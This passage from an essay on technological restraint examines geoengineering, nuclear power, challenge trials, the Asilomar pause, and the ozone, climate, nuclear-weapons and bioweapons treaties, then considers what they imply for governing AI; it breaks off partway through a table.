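Heninger thinks opponents of geoengineering succeeded by stopping it early. Until 2006 the subject was taboo, and researchers published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments then met opposition. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon after protests by campaigners and a dispute over a patent application. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a test flight in northern Sweden because environmental groups and the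 Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Neither test would have measurably affected the climate. But governments seem unwilling to use geoengineering without evidence from experiments, and opponents resist the experiments partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe.

The taboo has weakened further since then. Only a few years ago, hundreds of scientists supported the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a proposal that governments stop paying for such research. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberately intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Investors have become interested too. The start-up Stardust hopes to sell to governments, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to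 develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026).

Gruener (2026) complains in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of research papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use these particles responsibly. Gruener's organisation, Reflective, has published a plan for finding out, the *SAI Research Roadmap*. The three stages before any deliberate cooling, which include small outdoor experiments, would cost about $370 million to $1.4 billion. That is little more than the lowest estimate for one year of geoengineering.

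In climate models, the particles consistently start to cool the planet within months. But Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that the cooling would be uneven and that model results differ on whether some regions would get more rain or less. A country whose harvest failed might blame whoever sprayed the particles, even if the weather would have been bad anyway.

No international body has decided what to do. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions and adopted neither. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) quotes researchers who conclude that existing international law points away from using the technology. But the fear of a lone actor may be exaggerated. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) features a researcher who found that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. If only a few rich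 states could use the technology, the unilateralist's curse would be weaker than in the earlier example of twenty countries.

### The same reactors, four different policies

France turned to nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973. Its government announced the plan without public or parliamentary debate, and reactors came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after the first of its two referendums on nuclear power.

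The United States restricted nuclear power through safety rules rather than a ban. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening the rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023 American companies had completed only one reactor begun after 1978. Heninger is unsure whether activists used the rules deliberately to stop the industry or the commission had no reason to care about costs.

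To estimate the loss, AI Impacts supposes that American builders could match those in South Korea, whose construction costs are a quarter as high. Construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a price of $150 per megawatt-hour would fall to

150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60

This is similar to the price of electricity from natural gas and, on Heninger's reading of several estimates, about $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, it would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year.

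These figures are probably too high for the present day. Coal supplied 45% of American electricity in 2010 but only 20% in 2022, so a new reactor would now often replace gas. Replacing gas would save almost no money and prevent only about 2,000 deaths a year. South Korea may also build cheaply for reasons other than its regulations, such as long practice with the same designs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) blames the failure of earlier American nuclear revivals on construction delays and cost overruns, as well as waste and safety concerns.

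Germany is a clearer case, because it closed reactors that were already running. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to phase them out, and the last three shut down in April 2023. One study that Heninger cites estimates that closing the first half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. It estimates the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste at $0.2 billion a year.

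Some of this restraint is now ending. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, though Taiwan closed its last reactor the same month. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026) counts $17.5 billion in recent federal financing. Much of the pressure comes from technology companies that need electricity for AI, as *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) describes.

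Trump also told the commission to reconsider its assumption that every extra dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. AI Impacts had the impression that most scientists reject this model. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), who both support nuclear power, criticise the case against the model and argue that the government is weakening safety rules for the sake of AI. In an interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, Guerra said of nuclear power, "It's safe because we make it safe," and credited the time that regulators spend on licensing and on learning from mistakes. If Guerra is right, part of what Heninger counts as the cost of regulation helped keep the death rate in his calculation low.

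Lighter rules would not remove every obstacle to nuclear power. The United States still has no permanent storage site for its most radioactive waste, and The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won’t Save the AI Buildout* warns that one accident or one project far over budget could set the industry back again.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the disease. This approach takes about two months and needs far fewer people.

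The rules on challenge trials grew out of abuses. Between 1954 and 1971, researchers infected mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York with hepatitis. After this and other scandals, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards, committees that must approve research on people. The boards have since allowed dozens of challenge trials, but they don't have to justify a refusal, and researchers cannot appeal.

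During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials. British researchers eventually gave the virus to 36 healthy young adults. About half became infected and none became seriously ill, but by then regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have made vaccines available two months sooner. The pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months. Two months' share of that is $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion, along with about 100,000 deaths. A second method, which compares monthly deaths before and after the vaccine, gives only 20,000 deaths.

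The two-month saving is doubtful, though. Researchers must first grow the virus to a medical standard and find a safe dose, which AI Impacts itself says takes at least eight months. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so a challenge trial could have started in September and ended in November, when Pfizer reported the results of its ordinary trial. To save two months, researchers would have had to finish preparing by July.

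Heninger also considers a much riskier plan, in which volunteers would have caught the virus directly from patients in March 2020. That might have saved six months, but he calls the estimate very speculative, partly because factories might not have been ready to make the vaccine. The trillions of dollars in the table are better read as an upper limit. Preparing for the next pandemic could still be very valuable.

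Ethics boards have slowed the use of challenge trials but haven't stopped it. These trials are now standard for vaccines against diseases such as malaria and dengue, according to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*. *Human Challenge Trial of a Nucleoside-Modified Messenger Ribonucleic Acid Influenza Vaccine* (Lindert, Mann and colleagues, 2025) reports one for a new type of influenza vaccine.

### How biologists paused their own work

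By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would use DNA from tumour viruses. The committee could not enforce its request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

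In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to the danger of each experiment. The safest work needed little more than good laboratory habits. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained off limits. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to drop the restrictions. Lawyers helped persuade others that they needed rules by explaining who could be sued after an accident.

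In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines that scientists had to follow to keep their grants. No serious accident occurred, and new research suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

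The biologists could coordinate more easily than most rivals can. There were few of them, and many knew each other. They published their methods, so others would probably have learned of a breach. One public agency paid for much of the American work, and hardly any companies were involved yet. The pause was short, so nobody who kept to it risked falling far behind. In terms of the race between two developers, neither side had much to gain by defecting and each could trust the other, which is close to an assurance game. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement becomes much harder once scientists who work for companies dominate a field.

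The organisers also made agreement easier by concentrating on laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting a programme to make weapons with the new methods. The agreement worked among people who wanted to avoid accidents, but it included no way to prevent deliberate misuse.

### How common is restraint?

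Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that some actors had reason to pursue. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that such restraint is more common than people think. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, and says many need much more research.

The cases vary widely. Japan's rulers banned firearms for 250 years. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up plans for "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage.

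Maas thinks people undercount cases of restraint because the weapons that states built are better known than the ones they dropped. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see restraint where a project was too expensive or performed badly. Many of these projects may have ended for those reasons, and Maas accepts that some apparently did. A useful test is whether the project would have gone ahead if it had been perfectly safe. The Harvard balloon flight surely would have. Nuclear-powered aircraft probably would not, because they were costly and long-range missiles could do the same job. The sawmills don't count as restraint either, because nobody decided to hold them back.

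A list of cases also can't show how often restraint happens, because nobody has counted the technologies that people could have held back but did not. But even if only a tenth of the 160 cases passed the test, those 16 examples of people giving up something they wanted would be enough to show that restraint is possible.

Some critics would exclude old societies such as shogunate Japan. Maas replies in *No True Scotland* that nobody has found a principled line between "technological" civilisations and the rest, so researchers should include old cases and judge how much weight each deserves. This is fair, but a firearms ban on an isolated island is weak evidence about companies that compete worldwide.

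### Why does restraint last?

A social norm is strongest when it supports an enforceable rule. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators, it would have faced a fine and been shunned by doctors, and might not have survived. But norms are usually local, which is why France could build reactors while Italy closed them. Scientists work across borders, so a taboo among them can spread further.

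Respected scientists are most influential when a field is young. A few biologists were able to pause genetic engineering in 1974, when few laboratories could do it. The same influence can end restraint, as when Paul Crutzen's 2006 essay helped overcome scientists' reluctance to study solar geoengineering.

Regulators have a different reason for caution, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely credit them for approving something useful. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 1% chance of killing a volunteer. On average it would save about 900 lives, but a review board that gets no credit for those lives and would face an inquiry if a volunteer died is better off refusing. Lawmakers can use this bias to hold back a technology despite commercial pressure, though it will stop good projects as well as bad ones.

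Memorable accidents can sustain opposition to a technology for decades. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to abandon nuclear power. The number of deaths does not explain such reactions, since the worst dam collapse killed about 200,000 people and few people outside China have heard of it. Before Fukushima, people already feared nuclear power because of its link with nuclear weapons, and Germany had a well-organised movement against it.

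Restraint can also become permanent, because people learn how to make things cheaply and safely by making them. If every doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20%, three doublings cut it to 51% of what it was (0.8³). A technology that nobody builds stays expensive, which becomes another reason not to build it. American nuclear rules seem to have had this effect well beyond the United States. Heninger writes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that even countries now building reactors use types developed before 1970.

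### Were these good decisions?

Asilomar looks like the best of these cases. The biologists gave up a few months of work while they knew little about the dangers, and relaxed the rules as they learned more. They might have been lucky, since the dangers turned out to be small, but the plan would have made sense even if the dangers had been large.

Judging by Heninger's figures, Germany was probably wrong to close working reactors, because the deaths from burning more coal far outweigh the expected harm from accidents. It is less clear whether the United States was wrong to hold back nuclear power, because nobody knows how much cheaper reactors could have become without also becoming less safe. Ethics boards probably reject too much research, but before they existed, researchers infected disabled children.

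Heninger thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, but this is hard to establish without the experiments that campaigners have blocked. Refusing to use the technology now is reasonable, since nobody can predict its effects on rainfall. Blocking small experiments is harder to defend, because it prevents people from finding out whether the refusal is right. Opponents of the experiments argue that research makes use more likely and gives governments an excuse to delay cutting emissions. But governments were slow to cut emissions even when geoengineering was taboo.

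### Do the world's elites think too much alike?

In *The World Forager Elite*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why other countries so rarely take the lead when one country's rules cripple a useful technology, even though they should be eager to. He points out that countries have made similar choices about aircraft, human cloning and radio frequencies, and that almost none allowed challenge trials early in the pandemic.

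Hanson's answer is that elites around the world talk to each other, reach a consensus and press regulators everywhere to follow it. He compares them to a band of foragers who settle disputes by gossip and have no formal leader, though members with prestige have much more influence. A regulator who departs from the consensus will take far more blame if something goes wrong. As a result, he argues, policy varies more over time than between countries, and the world tries too few alternatives.

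There are several other explanations. One of Hanson's readers thought that regulation follows accidents, because grieving families and lawyers press politicians to prevent another. The same reader suggested that experts in a small industry naturally settle on the same best practice. Another objected that a catastrophe eventually corrects a regulator who is too lax, but nothing similar corrects one who is too strict. The economist John Nye pointed out that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, so those countries write the first rules, which cautious regulators elsewhere later copy.

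These explanations make different predictions. If accidents drive policy, countries should tighten their rules together after a disaster. But after Fukushima, Germany abandoned nuclear power while France kept it, which also counts against Hanson's account. If regulators are following best practice, they should loosen rules when evidence shows that a danger was exaggerated, as the NIH did. If countries copy the first regulator, they should repeat its mistakes even if their elites never discussed the matter. Hanson's account fits the pandemic best, since many governments changed course within weeks. But those governments also had new evidence from overwhelmed hospitals in Italy, and Sweden chose not to lock down.

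Whether conformity is harmful depends on the technology. Suppose 20 countries each have a 60% chance of choosing good rules for reactors. If they choose independently, at least one will almost certainly get it right, and the others can learn from it. If they all copy one country, there is a 40% chance that nobody gets it right. Independent choices are more dangerous for mirror bacteria, because a single country with lax rules could expose all the others. Hanson's complaint is therefore strongest for technologies whose accidents stay local and weakest for those that could cause a global catastrophe.

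### Who could have kept the profits?

AI Impacts gives the main reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting great temptation. The benefits to society were huge, but it is unclear who could have collected them, so the temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Most of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power would go to people who breathe cleaner air, and they don't pay the power company for it. Heninger thought that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by selling a vaccine two months earlier. In its later overview, the group is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

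Recent events fit this doubt. American nuclear policy has loosened as some of the world's richest companies have begun to want reactors for themselves, and geoengineering now has investors who hope to sell it. The US government and the outlook for the climate have also changed, so profit may not be the main cause. But restraint will be harder to achieve with AI if it lasts only while nobody can make much money by ending it. AI Impacts expected developers to keep more of the value of AI than anyone could keep from geoengineering or nuclear power, and noted that Microsoft had already invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

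Heninger is more hopeful in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He disputes the claim, made by several writers, that only a worldwide police state could stop AI for long. He argues that ordinary regulation held back nuclear power for about 50 years while the rest of the economy kept growing. Governments would not have to control everyone, because training the most advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power and only one or a few companies can do the cutting-edge work at some stages of the supply chain. He also doubts that policy-makers can tell the economic promises of AI from the hype around other technologies. That argument is weaker now that technology companies are backing new power stations to run AI.

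Nuclear power was also easier to regulate than AI would be. Inspectors can recognise a reactor long before it is finished, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. And two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that prevents half of them avoids about half of the danger. Preventing half of AI projects would achieve much less if a single system could endanger everyone.

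## Why did elites coordinate on ozone but not on carbon or nuclear weapons?

A country can close its own reactors, but it needs other countries' help to repair the ozone layer or end an arms race. Scientists have warned governments about several dangers of this kind. Governments have almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy ozone, but they have done far less about greenhouse gases and failed to prevent a nuclear arms race. They also banned biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty on a huge scale.

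These cases make two useful pairs for comparison. Ozone loss and climate change both come from long-lived gases that many countries emit. Nuclear and biological weapons both involved rivalry between the same two superpowers.

### Ozone: thirteen years from warning to treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced as a safer replacement for refrigerants that could burn or poison people. By the 1970s their main use was in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told the Senate that the idea was "purely speculative".

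In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein traces what followed. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Skin cancer was easy to picture, and giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most sprays. European governments preferred voluntary codes, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers, heavily influenced Britain's. The sceptics had a reasonable case at this stage. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have supported the spray ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

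The evidence became much stronger in 1985, when researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. A year later DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, the company's reputation was at risk, and its chemists were making progress on substitutes. The 1978 ban had also left American producers with less to lose than their European rivals. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes and stop foreign firms from undercutting them with CFCs.

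In the Reagan administration, EPA wanted strict controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, but the budget office was sceptical. A study by the president's economic advisers helped to settle the disagreement. It found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, using either industry's estimate or EPA's.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. This was a compromise between the 95% cut that the United States wanted and the freeze that Europe preferred. Developing countries had a ten-year grace period, and a fund later helped them pay to comply. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would lose most of its customers, and that loss grew as more countries joined.

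Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs completely. Countries have now stopped more than 99% of the production and use of the chemicals the treaty controls, according to Meteorological Technology International. The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*).

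The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes to unusual weather. The hole would have been larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that recovery could take up to a decade longer because of space debris and rising emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials.

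Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. The monitoring instruments need funding, though, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

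### Why the same approach failed on carbon

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries. Sunstein compares what American officials and economists expected each treaty to do for the United States. His figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto:

| | Montreal, all members comply | Montreal, the US acts alone | Kyoto, all members comply | Kyoto, the US acts alone |
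|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |

EPA's ozone figures are open to question because the agency counted skin cancers as far ahead as 2165. A later Canadian study, which stopped at 2060, implies benefits of about $1.1 trillion for the whole world, less than a third of EPA's figure for the United States alone. But even if EPA had overstated the treaty's benefits by a factor of 170, the United States would still have broken even.

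On these figures, the United States had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. But it still needed them to make cuts too, because acting alone would have reduced the damage for only a few decades. The EPA expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

The Kyoto figures are based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The treaty set no limits for China, India or other developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest, and its targets for rich countries were only slightly below their 1990 emissions. The United States would have lost money even if every member had complied.

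In 1987 the US Senate voted 80–2 for strong action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it. Europe went the other way, from reluctance on ozone to enthusiasm on climate. This reversal is strong evidence against the idea that some countries are simply more cautious than others. Promises were also easier for some countries to keep. Russia agreed to hold its emissions at or below their 1990 level when its economic collapse had already cut them to about 70% of that level.

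Sunstein expected many members of the Kyoto Protocol to miss their targets. Canada withdrew in 2011, but the countries that stayed met their targets for 2008 to 2012. Some had to buy permits from other countries, and the financial crisis helped. The treaty's main weakness was that it required little of most countries.

The lawyer Daniel Magraw, in a reply published alongside a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that it plays down important differences between ozone and climate, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* argues instead that national totals are a poor guide to what politicians will do. This fits Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organise best. DuPont could replace CFCs with another of its own products, but coal companies had no similar replacement for coal.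 Companies also influenced what politicians believed about the costs. One industry-funded study estimated that Kyoto would cost each household $2,700 a year, which Sunstein regards as wildly inflated. An early government estimate was that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110.

If Nordhaus and Boyer were right, rejecting Kyoto was not clearly a mistake, but it was a mistake to put so little in its place. Sunstein thought that a better treaty, with worldwide permit trading and limits for developing countries, would have been worth having. The 2015 Paris Agreement includes nearly every country but lets each choose its own target. The latest pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, while a path that briefly overshoots 1.5°C of warming and then returns to it needs a cut of 45%. These figures come from the UN Environment Programme's summary in Desdemona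 Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall 0.4% in 2026, partly because of clean energy and partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. It does not yet project a lasting decline.

The ozone treaty may have done more for the climate than Kyoto could have. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and so are many of the chemicals that replaced them. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down the replacements too. This should prevent 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). That is at least ten times as much as Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to prevent.

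### The bomb: who should go first?

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a group of American officials and advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed placing atomic energy under international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, as their proposal became known, argued that inspections would not be enough. A country can use the same materials and many of the same plants for electricity or for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at its intentions.

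Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes a plan for an international agency that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant in national hands would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the others would at least know in time to respond.

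President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. On 14 June 1946 he told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out the controls. It also refused to give up its veto.

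Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs and then hope that Stalin let the inspectors in. Neither side could bind itself to carry out its half of the bargain later, a difficulty Daron Acemoglu sees in political bargains generally. Splitting the exchange into small steps would have reduced the risk at each one, but the Americans would still have known how to build more bombs.

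The veto mattered less than the argument about it suggested. Americans feared that a violator would veto its own punishment, while the Soviet Union knew that most UN members then sided with the United States and could outvote it. But punishing a great power would probably have meant war under any voting rules. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, disliked Baruch's addition for much this reason.

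In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A more tactful plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Success would also have been dangerous, because a single agency in charge of the world's uranium could have held back nuclear power everywhere,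 with no country outside its control to show that this was a mistake.

### What smaller bargains achieved

Signore Galilei draws the lesson that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The later history of arms control supports this. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. To check for these, the Americans had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union had offered no more than three.

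Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. From 1972 the superpowers also limited their missile launchers, which satellites could count. Inspectors came later, with a 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.

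The number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. It is hard to say how much of this the treaties achieved, because most of the fall came as the Cold War ended and both sides wanted fewer weapons anyway.

Much of this system has collapsed. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. New START expired in February 2026, ending the legal limit of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on each side. China, whose arsenal is growing, never accepted such a limit.

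### A ban that nobody could check

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had spent more than two decades developing. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson added that biological weapons could be cheap, so by perfecting them the United States would mostly be helping weaker countries learn to threaten it. On this view, as with CFCs, restraint served American interests whatever other countries did.

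Nixon's decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons under the cover of a network of civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Even Meselson, a leading expert, could not tell from outside that this was false, and he found the explanation plausible when he looked into it during the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city that found most of the victims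 had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Inspections would have helped, but they are harder for biological weapons than for missiles because a factory can grow vaccine bacteria and anthrax in similar tanks. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defence research. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided banning useful research by allowing work on vaccines and treatments, but the Soviet Union used that permission as cover for its weapons programme.

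### What separates the four cases?

| | Ozone | Carbon | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Key actors** | A few chemical companies and their governments | Every large economy | Two in 1946, nine now | Two superpowers at first, many countries now |
| **Cost of restraint** | Low | High | High if a rival cheats | Low, in American eyes |
| **Substitutes** | On the way by 1986 | Few in 1997, many now | None that deter as well | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers |
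| **Who gains from defection** | Producers outside the treaty, until it restricted trade | Users and sellers of cheap fossil fuel | A country that secretly keeps or builds bombs | A country that wants a secret weapon |
| **Ease of verification** | Good, from air samples | Good for fuel, worse for forests and methane | Good for missiles, poor for hidden warheads | Very poor |
| **Visible harm** | An ozone hole and a link to skin cancer | Gradual and spread out | Two destroyed cities | Little |
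| **Elite agreement** | Strong by 1987 | Broad on the science, weak on who pays | Broad on the danger, weak on the terms | Strong on paper |
| **Outcome** | Over 99% phased out | Emissions still near their peak | An arms race, then partial limits | A ban that one superpower broke |

Three cases suggest that no single factor explains whether elites coordinate. The Baruch Plan failed even though it needed the consent of only two superpowers and everyone at the talks knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Countries have not cut carbon emissions adequately despite broad scientific agreement. Yet countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any way to verify compliance.

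A combination of two factors fits better: how much leaders thought they were giving up, and how easily others could check compliance. Agreement came most easily where the sacrifice seemed small, as with CFCs and biological weapons, and in both cases the United States acted before there was a treaty. Compliance then seems to have depended on whether others could check. Ozone restraint was easy to check and it worked, while the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban, which was almost impossible to check. Carbon cuts were expensive but fairly easy to check, and governments made modest promises that they mostly kept. The Baruch Plan failed; it required large sacrifices and was hard to check. Nuclear rivals began to make progress when they chose limits that they could monitor for themselves.

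This pattern is only a hypothesis. Each combination of factors has only one example, so any other difference between the cases could explain the outcomes. All four cases are famous, and less famous treaties might not fit the pattern. Sunstein warned against drawing general conclusions from the two cases he studied, and four cases are not a much stronger basis for them. The factors also affect each other. CFC substitutes made a treaty easier to accept, but early restrictions had given companies a reason to develop those substitutes. If costs fall because governments act, a high initial cost does not prove that agreement is impossible.

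### Where does AI fall?

AI is closest to ozone in the number of key actors, because only a few companies in a few countries build the most advanced systems. That number could grow as the methods spread and become cheaper.

Restraint looks more like the carbon case for AI, or even harder, because developers would have to give up such large expected gains. Substitutes exist for some purposes, such as specialised systems that help design drugs but can do little else, but nobody has a safer product that would do everything companies hope to get from more powerful general systems. A developer that kept going while the others stopped could gain customers, and perhaps a military advantage for its country, unless the developer lost control of the system.

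Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier than limits on biological weapons, because a large data centre is easy to find but it is hard to tell what it is computing. Elites also agree only partly. In September 2026, for example, company leaders split over a slowdown.

AI has not caused harm as visible as Hiroshima or the ozone hole. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such vivid harm before governments have to decide how to control them. If so, leaders would have to make large sacrifices based on predictions, which they did not do in any of these four cases.

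The ozone negotiators also had time. They reached a treaty 13 years after the first clear warning, and it still worked because the damage built up slowly and most of it will heal. If AI caused a sudden or permanent catastrophe, a treaty that took as long could be too late.

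## Who is deciding about the risks of AI, and how?

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system can be, and no single authority decides whether one is safe enough to build or release. As of December 2026, company leaders make most of these decisions. Governments influence them through laws, requests and threats, and each level of authority weighs different things:

| Level | Who decides | What they mainly weigh | What binds |
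|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Chief executives and boards | Safety, sales, rivals' progress | Their own promises |
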